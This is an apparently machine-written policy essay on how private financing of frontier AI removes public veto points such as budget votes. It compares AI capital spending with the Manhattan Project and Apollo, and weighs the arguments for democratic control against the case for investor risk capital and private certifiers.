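# Privately financed frontier AI and the loss of public veto points

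## What a veto point is and how frontier AI is paid for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Private companies finance almost all of this work from their own profits and with money from shareholders and lenders. Congress funded earlier expensive American projects, such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, and could have refused to. No legislature has had to authorise or fund the development of frontier AI. Some writers conclude that the public has lost a decision it should have kept. Others think investors judge projects more strictly than legislators do because their own money is at stake. Still others want a public power to refuse dangerous models, whoever paid for them. The disagreement depends on what counts as a power to refuse and whose money is involved.

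### Stopping, delaying and being heard

The term "veto point" comes from comparative politics. The political scientist Ellen Immergut used it in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990) to explain why Sweden, France and Switzerland ended up with such different health systems, although doctors in all three countries organised against state control of their work. She traced the difference to the rules for making laws. Swiss opponents of a law could force a national referendum by gathering signatures, and the threat of one was often enough to make legislators retreat. In Sweden, a government with a secure parliamentary majority could pass a law without giving doctors another chance to block it. On this account, a veto point is a stage in lawmaking where a proposal can be blocked, and a lobby's power depends on whether it can reach one.

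George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), shifted attention from the places where a decision can be blocked to the people who can block it. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A president can be one, and so can a small party whose votes keep a coalition in office. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart. But a player who always wants what another player wants adds no constraint, so two chambers under one disciplined party behave much like a single chamber.

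Both theories concern legislation, but they also apply to projects. A veto point is a stage in a decision at which some person or body can lawfully stop it. Tsebelis's test of necessity matters here because a bank that refuses a loan does not stop a project if another bank will lend.

A veto is the power to refuse, though people often use the word for the power to delay or the right to be heard. The British House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the Commons can pass them without its consent. US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of their major actions, usually with public comment, but an agency that has done the study properly may then go ahead with a harmful project. Commenters can sue over a careless study and may win some delay, but they can't bargain the way someone with a veto can. A county board that can refuse to rezone a field for a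 data center can also demand a quieter cooling system as a condition of approval.

Delay can still end an AI project because waiting is so expensive. Anthropic has five-year leases on some of its chips, and some of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). If a five-year lease has already started, a year's wait for a grid connection uses up a fifth of it.

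Vetoes protect whatever the law already allows, so private finance changes their effect. The House, the Senate and the president must agree to fund a federal programme, so any of them can block it. A company can buy chips and train a model without their agreement. Stopping the company would require a new law, which any of the three could also block.

### What a frontier model needs

Training a model means repeatedly running huge amounts of text and other data through it while a program adjusts the billions of numbers that determine its output. This takes thousands of specialised chips working together, a data centre to house and cool them, a great deal of electricity, and a staff of researchers and engineers. People in the field call the chips' work "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations.

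*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), by Arden Berg and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that an American crash programme could manage a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. It puts the training of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The larger run would need the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, while the whole of New York City uses an average of 5.7 gigawatts. Nobody has announced a run of that size, but the calculation shows why most of the bill is for hardware and power.

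Chips and related equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, as Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. This equipment also wears out or goes out of date quickly. Google expects its servers to last about six years and its data centres seven to 40. The same machines train new models and run finished ones for customers, and company accounts rarely separate the two uses.

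### Who pays

Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data-centre fleets, spend the most. Their capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) has climbed through the year. In February 2026, Fortune put the combined plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at more than $630 billion. By the end of October, the four expected to spend $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026): $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher figure of $828 billion, which takes the top of each range and includes as much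 as $88 billion from SpaceX, now the owner of Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

Most of this money has come from the companies' own businesses. Microsoft alone took in almost $183 billion in cash from operations in its last financial year. But Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow (operating cash minus capital spending) at $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter.

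The hyperscalers therefore borrow. They and data-centre developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year before, according to *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Broader counts are higher. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also gives a Federal Reserve measure above $680 billion, which includes public bond sales and securities sold only to large institutions but omits debt that borrowers place privately with a few lenders.

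Some of the least visible borrowing happens in private credit, where investment funds lend directly instead of buying bonds on a public market. In one arrangement, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company that borrows money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies chip technology, guarantees much of the debt, so lenders rely on Broadcom's credit more than on Anthropic's. Forkast puts such debt at $71 billion and mentions a preliminary follow-on deal of $36 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives about $35 billion for one such company, with Broadcom guaranteeing $29 billion. The $35 billion and $36 billion add up to $71 billion, so Forkast's total probably includes the preliminary deal.

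Meta will put in about $8 billion, or 20%, of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Outside investors will provide the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings.

AI companies also sell shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May and a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, and SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's new shareholders got a minority of the votes, because a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of them on most matters. Some of the money raised from investors returns to them as revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) points out that all three sell it computing and buy its models.

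The financing depends on long-term contracts. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026. It rents instead, and a developer can use Anthropic's long lease to borrow the cost of the building. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts last 20 years, and it bears the fuel costs of some gas-fired plants without a cap. Customers are supposed to cover these costs eventually. They paid Anthropic $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

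These funding sources differ in how many outsiders have to agree. A hyperscaler that spends its own operating cash needs only the consent of its managers and board. If it borrows, lenders can refuse, although one refusal matters only if the others refuse too. As their free cash flow falls, hyperscalers therefore depend somewhat more on lenders' judgement than they did two years ago.

### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

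Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times, and journalists have reported very different totals for the commitments it lists. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest total, $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, from a 10 November amendment. Earlier totals covered less, or the same obligations at an earlier date.

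| Total | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Computing deals that start in 2026 and 2027, for terms of one to 20 years | Forlini |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus an estimated $125–150 billion of further capacity for 2028–31 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven infrastructure contracts; Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value, or $441 billion | Tully |
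| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase and lease commitments, early November | AP |
| $900.9 billion | The same total, a week later | EconoTimes |

The $417 billion figure is the hardest to confirm. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, describe it as future compute and infrastructure leases. Forlini dates the deals to 31 December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the year-end amounts that Global Data Center Hub took from the same prospectus. Those were $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases not yet started, or about $105 billion in total. By 30 June 2026 the two amounts had grown to $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion, and Anthropic then signed about $245 billion more. These three amounts add up to $832 billion, which is probably the source of the "about $800 billion" totals. The sum is unreliable because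 the categories overlap and some contracts may be counted twice.

The $900.9 billion figure is also incomplete. A week before that amendment, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported another $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments outside the stated total.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion, about half of its total obligations, before the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than the first year's obligations. Revenue was growing fast, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before, and the company is betting that this growth will continue.

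Adding these commitments to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would count some spending twice, because much of what Anthropic will pay goes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which spend it on the same chips and buildings.

### Compared with the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the highways and fibre

Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, cost 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, equivalent to $122 billion today. These figures imply a GDP of $30.5 trillion, which is about right for mid-2025. Adding about 5% for a year of growth and inflation gives roughly $32 trillion for 2026, so the four hyperscalers' $720–740 billion is about 2.3% of GDP.

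Estimates for the Moon programme differ. Berg and Ho give 0.8% of GDP at the peak, while Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, give about 0.4% a year for both Apollo and the Manhattan Project. The most likely reason is that the higher figure covers all of NASA rather than Apollo alone. The lower figure also looks like a peak rather than a yearly average. Apollo cost about $26 billion in nominal dollars from 1960 to 1973, when US GDP totalled about $12.3 trillion, so the average was 0.2%. The same calculation for the Manhattan Project, about $2 billion against $820 billion of GDP from 1942 to 1945, also gives a little over 0.2%.

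The interstate highways took longer to build. In 1956 Congress authorised $25 billion over thirteen years, or about 0.3% of GDP for the period. The system took far longer than planned and cost about $129 billion. Dividing that total by a single year's GDP would be misleading, because it combines dollars from four decades.

| Undertaking | Who paid | Peak-year share of GDP | Average share over the programme |
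|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Federal government | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Apollo | Federal government | 0.4% (all of NASA: 0.8%) | 0.2% |
| Interstate highways, 1957–69 plan | Federal government, with a smaller state share | – | 0.3% |
| Telecoms and fibre boom | Private investors | 1.2% | – |
| Four largest hyperscalers, 2026 | Private companies and their lenders | 2.3%, still rising | – |

The fibre figure for 2000 comes from Slok (2026), *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*. Slok is chief economist at Apollo Global Management, an investment firm that helps finance Anthropic's chips. He puts hyperscaler spending at 1.4% of GDP in 2025 and reports a consensus forecast of about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. Both are well below the 6.6% peak that housing construction reached in 2005.

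The 2.3% figure overstates American AI spending for two reasons. The companies build all over the world, while the denominator is US GDP alone, and their capital expenditure pays for much besides AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion, or 65%, was for its cloud division, and the rest went to things like warehouses. If that split held all year, excluding Amazon's other spending would lower the four-company share to about 2.0%, which would still include ordinary cloud computing.

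The comparison with the state programmes holds even if AI accounts for a much smaller share of the four companies' capital expenditure than assumed. NASA's peak share of 0.8% would be about $256 billion today, or 35% of what the companies are spending. The AI build-out would be smaller than NASA at its height only if AI accounted for less than about a third of that spending, and smaller than the Manhattan Project only if it accounted for less than a fifth. Congress voted the Manhattan Project's money largely without knowing what it was for.

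## The case that private money has removed a public decision

The writers who think private finance has taken a decision about frontier AI away from the public are mostly on the left. Grace Blakeley makes the complaint most bluntly in *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, which the socialist magazine Jacobin ran as *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026). She writes that big technology companies have spent $1 trillion on capital investment since the AI boom began, money that could have gone to renewable energy, new drugs or housing. She argues that a few owners made this choice, though people credit it to "the market". Large firms can lose money for years, as Amazon did, because, in her account, their investors are betting on a future monopoly.

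Other writers are more concerned with consent. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that the AI companies never asked the public's permission. It recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman talked in 2016 of letting much of the world elect members of a governance board, but this never happened. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* calls for a referendum on technologies that affect everyone. The worry about concentrated power is shared across party lines, and Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes both the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren on it.

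Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. The development of frontier AI affects nearly everyone, whether or not they use it.
2. The public should be able to refuse an undertaking with effects that wide.
3. When a state pays for a project, the budget vote gives the public's representatives a chance to refuse.
4. When companies pay, nobody acting for the public gets that chance.

So private finance has taken a decision away from the public.

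These four steps don't strictly show that private money took a decision away from the public. The US government never had a programme to build frontier models that companies then took over, and without private money there might have been nothing to vote on. But the case loses little if it makes the weaker claim that the public lacks a say it ought to have.

### Effects on people who never signed up

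AI affects people who don't use it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, notes in its guide to federal data-centre policy that a new data centre in one town can raise electricity bills across the utility's whole region. One developer moved a project across the state line after it met opposition in Memphis, but by AI Now's account the same people still breathe the same air. Other effects include lost jobs, deepfakes, surveillance and, in the worst forecasts, human extinction.

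Blakeley's claim that the $1 trillion is a use of "society's shared resources" is harder to establish, because the money belonged to companies. *AI First*, a report by Yau, Haugen and colleagues for the Climate and Community Institute, offers one reason to call some of it public: Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025. That is about a tenth of the $500–520 billion the three companies expect to spend on capital this year, so they could have paid the tax and still built most of what they are building.

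### From a right to be heard to a right to refuse

*The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas for the principle that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people they affect. This principle gives the public a right to be heard, but not a veto. A company could hold hearings in every state and still proceed as planned.

A stronger argument comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this test to a hypothetical superintelligent AI with a role in government, and finds that the AI fails because citizens could not effectively contest its decisions. By the same reasoning, if the public's safety depends on the goodwill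 of a few company executives, their good behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Still, Pettit asks for control that people can exercise through institutions, and courts, elections and regulators might provide it without a vote before anything is built.

It is also unclear who "the public" is. AI's effects cross borders, and Truthdig calls for involving people of every nation. A budget vote in Congress would represent American voters and leave out most of the people affected.

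Truthdig adds that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise, citing a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. But many people worry about things without wanting them banned. The argument doesn't depend on how the vote would go, because someone who would vote to continue can still object to not being asked.

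### Budgets, customers and subsidies

The claim about state projects holds only if legislators knew what they were funding and could vote on it separately. The Manhattan Project mostly did not meet those conditions, and whether other state projects did better is a historical question.

Critics of the claim about private money usually reply that customers can refuse by not buying. Blakeley answers that investors decided long before customers did. Her evidence on demand is weak, and the title *Nobody Asked for AI* is wrong, because customers pay Anthropic billions of dollars a month. Even Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, concede that usage is growing at a staggering rate. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) Her point about timing is better. Anthropic's spending commitments are about thirteen times its current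 yearly revenue, and today's customers can't have approved spending on that scale. People who don't buy the product also can't refuse it on behalf of their neighbours.

Yau and colleagues argue that the AI boom is "the result of political decisions", including subsidies, tax rates and deregulation. If they are right, public officials had at least some chance to refuse, which weakens the case that private money removed a public decision. In July 2025 Congress passed a tax law that lets companies deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment at once. The government also backed a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres.

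People who hold this view can reply that Congress was voting on taxes in general, and that much of the rest came from the president's executive orders. AI Now wants Congress to use its constitutional power over spending to require a vote before any federal aid goes to data centres under a July 2025 order. This would give legislators a veto over the subsidies, but it would not stop a company that can pay for its own data centres.

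### The technologies nobody voted on

The strongest objection is that nobody voted on cars, television or smartphones either, though all of them changed the lives of people who never bought one. If wide effects were enough to require public permission, inventors would have needed it for many common technologies, and the industries threatened by their inventions would have lobbied hard against granting it.

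The objection also rests on a principle. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* argues that free societies should leave most questions to families, churches and businesses, because people disagree and only public policy forces a single answer on them all. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against treating democracy as a way to find the majority's values and impose them on everyone else. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, rejects the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI because he thinks the reasons for it are weak. But he is objecting to broad participation, and a legislature can refuse something without asking everyone to help design it.

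Scale can't be what makes AI different. The AI build-out is taking a far larger share of GDP than Apollo did, but the housing boom took a larger share still without a national vote. Concentrated control is a better explanation, since a handful of companies make the decisions. But the traditional remedies for concentrated control are competition law and regulation of prices and service, and neither gives the public a chance to stop the technology.

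Irreversibility is a stronger argument. For most technologies, voters can wait and see, because a late rule is still worth having. Legislators required seat belts long after cars became common. American drivers started buying leaded petrol in 1923, and the ban for road vehicles took full effect only in 1996. The delay did harm, but the ban was still worth having. Where a mistake can't be undone, a late rule is useless, so the public has to be able to refuse beforehand.

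Data centres can mostly be taken back. *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 paper listed in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Project on Public Options and Governance*, proposes turning any that a crash leaves stranded into a public cloud service. Models are harder to take back, since nobody can recall one whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) are free to download. The extreme case is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and it proposes a ban that might last decades. It cites a public statement calling for a prohibition until there is both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", which makes consent a separate condition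 from safety. Rost reports that the statement has over 133,000 signatures, and that Anthony Aguirre, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider building superintelligence without humanity's consent an impermissible imposition.

The third and most persuasive answer is the risk to outsiders. Truthdig compares the AI companies to a fertiliser maker whose chief executive announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. Its second comparison, to a burger chain whose customers might drop dead, is weaker because customers choose to eat there. According to the article, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that AI might kill everyone, but he gave that number in 2025 for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. No one would let the fertiliser company proceed even at a hundredth of that risk.

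The objection overstates its case, because the law already treats private technologies that could kill bystanders differently from televisions. Such technologies often need approval from an official who can refuse it. An American company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor and approval to sell a new drug, although no citizen votes on either.

The argument from risk preserves the claim that the public should be able to say no, but it makes private finance less important to that claim. A reactor needs a licence because it is dangerous, regardless of who paid for it, and a model that could kill millions would be just as dangerous if Congress had funded it. The argument therefore supports requiring approval for models, whoever funds them. Private finance matters only because it removes the budget vote, a crude substitute for such approval.

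### Ways of putting the decision back

Some of these writers would start by blocking data centres. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control of AI. Astra Taylor and Saul Levin's Guardian article, *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech* (2026), argues that data centres give people a physical place to confront an industry they can't otherwise reach. It quotes the antitrust expert Zephyr Teachout: "If you want democratic governance of AI, block datacenters." Communities have already stalled dozens of projects. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would use a ban on new data centres as leverage, keeping it in place until Congress regulates AI.

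The academic Holly Buck, also writing in Jacobin, called the movement a dead end that would only deny poor people the benefits of AI. Taylor and Levin reply that she wants democratic control without explaining how to get it. Their criticism is fair, but their own route is indirect. A county can refuse a data centre on its land, but it can't write rules for models. AI Now accepts that developers can move to a neighbouring area, which is why it wants the moratorium to be national. State legislatures can also be blocked, as when Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month pause that the legislature had passed.

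Public ownership would be more direct. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, defines public AI as both computing, data and models that the government owns and runs, and regulation of private AI firms like that of public utilities. Sitaraman and Pascal expect Congress, the courts and the press to watch a public lab more closely than a private one. They would also prefer that public employees be the first to encounter any dangerous capabilities, in a classified facility and without commercial pressure to release early.

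That last hope depends on the public lab being ahead. A government lab that runs alongside private ones gives the public an alternative supplier but leaves OpenAI free to do as it likes. Getting ahead would also be very expensive. The Energy Department had requested $455 million for its AI programme, which Sitaraman and Pascal describe as a step in the right direction. The four largest hyperscalers now spend that much on capital in under six hours. In a point-by-point critique of the paper, Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, calls the idea of "more affordable mission-driven staff" absurd in a field where companies pay so much. He also thinks that building a parallel system to compete with the largest companies is "not tractable".

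Schneier and Sanders would avoid the cost by having the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandon them. The government would then run them as national laboratories under congressional oversight, which would create a real budget vote. But investors haven't abandoned them, and Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests that they are still keen.

The proposal closest to a veto is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares. A seven-member commission would vote those shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". Half the votes would be enough to defeat a shareholder resolution that needs a majority. But shareholders elect directors and seldom vote on what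 a company builds, so the commission would have to get people onto the board who were willing to block such decisions.

The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The president's role is awkward for writers who blame the current government for the boom. President Trump has said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, and his administration is already taking stakes in other companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, see civic benefits in such deals. Sitaraman and Pascal concede that the federal government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they want independent oversight of any public AI. Tsebelis's point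 about veto players also applies, because a public owner adds no constraint if it wants the data centres built as much as the companies do.

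## The case that investors risking their own money are the better check

A government that wants a project built is a poor judge of whether it should go ahead. Some scholars of large public works conclude that an investor who will lose money if the project fails is a better judge. Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) make the fullest version of this argument in *Megaprojects and Risk*, a study of giant bridges, tunnels and railways. They argue that promoters understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval, so parliaments vote on false numbers. If they are right, the budget vote was a weaker safeguard than its defenders suppose.

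### How wrong the forecasts are

*What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2004) uses a sample of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion at 1995 prices. Nine in ten cost more than the estimate decision-makers had when they chose to build. The averages below exclude inflation.

| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun |
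|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

Overruns did not shrink over the 70 years that the data cover. Rail lines also carried an average of 51% fewer passengers than forecast, according to Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2013). His *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports more extreme risks for large computing projects, one in six of which overran by an average of 200%. Flyvbjerg also estimates that only about one megaproject in a thousand comes in on budget, on time and with the promised benefits. He multiplies three one-in-ten chances, which works only if the three are unrelated. His data show that slow projects overrun more, so the true share is probably higher.

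Flyvbjerg's explanation, that many underestimates are deliberate, is more contentious than his figures. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters learn, but these did neither. He doubts that optimism alone could survive in a profession for 70 years. British planners and officials also told him and the consultancy Cowi that people often knew a budget was too low and kept quiet, because a high figure would hurt the chance of national funding. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013: "If people knew the real cost from the start, nothing would ever be approved." Flyvbjerg also says the premier of New South Wales deliberately misled his parliament about the Sydney Opera House, which went 1,400% over budget.

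Because projects compete for money, those with the most flattering estimates tend to get funded, and they are also the most likely to disappoint. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest".

### A third of the money at risk

The proposed remedy is to make approval depend on people who would lose money if the forecast were wrong. Where possible, a project should go ahead only if private financiers will put up at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee, even if the project is subsidised. They would check the promoter's forecasts or make their own, and the project would stop if too few of them invested. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) bases the one-third minimum on practical experience, so it is a rule of thumb. It also insists on "no comfy escape clauses" that would return the risk to taxpayers.

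The ban on guarantees matters because a guarantee makes a project look safer than it is. Lenders charge less when the state will repay them, but the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, points out that this only moves the risk from lenders to taxpayers. It probably also increases the total risk, since lenders no longer need to examine the project carefully. A federal guarantee of the kind OpenAI has sought would have the same effect.

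Risk capital is one of four instruments that Flyvbjerg and his co-authors recommend, which Wheeler's *Book Review* (2004) summarises:

- **Transparency:** promoters open their information to the public, independent experts review it, and affected groups take part early.
- **Performance specifications:** the government sets the goals, including those for safety and the environment, before anyone chooses a technical solution such as a bridge or a tunnel.
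- **Regulatory regime:** the government settles the economic rules in advance, including who will bear which risks and what other investments the project needs.
- **Risk capital:** private investors supply at least a third of the money and can lose it.

Only the last of these relies on investors. The authors say even a fully private megaproject needs deep public involvement in safety and the environment. They also accept state-owned companies as builders if a third of the capital is private and at risk. Robert Poole recommends the book in the Reason Foundation's *Addressing the "Big Dig Syndrome"* and wants global investors to carry the commercial risks, but he acknowledges that the book doesn't claim the private sector is inherently superior.

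Their rule also assumes that a public body has already decided it wants the project, and it gives investors a later chance to stop the project. With frontier AI, there is usually no such public decision.

### Whether financiers refuse bad projects

If investors risking their own money are the better check, they should turn down bad projects or insist on changes before they pay, and private projects should overrun their budgets less than public ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could test this on only 15 bridges and tunnels. The four private ones overran by 34% on average, the eight under ordinary public ownership by 23%, and the three belonging to state-owned companies by 110%. The gap between private and ordinary public ownership is not statistically significant. If ownership made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear in more than half of such samples (p = 0.589). Flyvbjerg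 and colleagues suspect that state-owned companies do badly because they escape both public scrutiny and competition, but three projects are too few to show that.

The Channel tunnel between Britain and France is a difficult case for the theory because its investors risked their own money and still funded it. Eurotunnel, the private owner, told them that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction costs ran 80% over budget and financing costs 140% over, while revenue was half the forecast. Many investors lost their money. Private finance protected taxpayers from the loss but didn't prevent the bad investment.

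Flyvbjerg's remedy works best if he is right that promoters mostly mislead on purpose, because investors risking their own money have a strong reason to catch lies. If promoters sincerely believe their inaccurate forecasts, investors may believe them too, especially during a boom.

In 2025 a developer announced a $7 billion data-centre campus for Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan. When it secured the financing in April 2026, the price was $16 billion. Investors negotiated on and off for months, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, and Bank of America then sold $14 billion of bonds for the project. The investors may have won better terms, but they financed it at more than twice the original price. The developer did not explain the increase, and some of it may reflect a bigger project.

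Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, seems to have been reshaped. It halted sites in Britain and Norway and declined to expand its main campus in Texas, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. But financiers may not have forced the change, because MEED blames permits, the grid, energy costs and hardware shortages as well as fears of a bubble. Worried shareholders also don't always have the votes to block a decision.

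The record may also understate how well investors work as a check. A database of finished bridges rarely includes projects that financiers rejected at the outset, so their best decisions are the hardest to see.

### Who uses a public veto

Supporters of permitting reform, who want fewer and faster approvals for building, add that public vetoes mostly serve people who already have what they want. A new block of flats helps future tenants who don't yet know they will live there, while the neighbours know exactly what they will lose. *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), by Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer, examines the minutes of planning meetings in towns around Boston. The people who spoke were older and more likely to own their homes than other residents, and most opposed new housing.

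Governments use their leverage in much the same way. Wheeler describes a German high-speed line between Cologne and Frankfurt that planners designed with one stop. Demands from state governments increased that to five, which raised the cost and slowed the trains.

Delay is also expensive. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. The estimate covers the owner's losses but not any benefit neighbours might get if the delay led to a better design.

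Reformers would also get little support from the finding by Flyvbjerg and colleagues that each additional year between the decision to build and the opening is associated with 4.64 percentage points more cost overrun. That period excludes slow approvals before the decision, and its length explains only about 12% of the variation in overruns. Some projects may also take longer because they are in trouble. The researchers recommend settling more of the problems before the decision, which could mean a longer approval process.

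Homeowners use the same hearings to try to keep tenants out of their street and to complain that a data centre's gas turbines keep them awake, so knowing who objects doesn't tell anyone whether the objection is good.

### Private regulators for frontier AI

The policy analyst Dean Ball similarly argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a central regulator would create a "legal chokepoint", where doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lobby to hold back products that compete with them. He also doubts that Congress would fund the regulator properly, since the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips is short of money despite support from both parties.

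Ball would have the government license several competing private bodies. Each would write its own safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to join a body, and which one. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims (civil lawsuits for injury or damage) over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body proved negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their immunity. He hopes this would keep careful developers away from lax certifiers.

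Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since nobody expects a phone company to compensate victims of phone fraud. But he accepts that developers must bear some of the cost of harm to outsiders, and he would keep them liable for harm from their own use of their models. His scheme contains no veto over development. A company that refuses to join, or loses its certificate, can continue at the risk of being held liable in court.

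The scheme's certifiers also don't pay for the harm if they are wrong, whereas Flyvbjerg's financiers were credible because they risked their own money. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares such certifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. Weil prefers the model of the early Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing body that fire insurers backed in 1894 because they had to pay when electrical faults burned buildings down. He would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer who misjudged a developer's safety would lose money.

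Legislators have so far shown more interest in private certifiers than in compulsory insurance. Connecticut has created a pilot programme for up to five certifiers. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, September 2026) reported that California had passed a law setting up a framework for certifiers to test frontier models before release. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire them.

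### Investors' losses and other people's

Investors closely study the chance that they will lose their money. They have a financial reason to care about harm to people outside the project only if it might cost the company something, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A data centre with a reliable tenant can be an excellent investment even if its turbines are noisy, and so can a popular model that also helps someone build a weapon.

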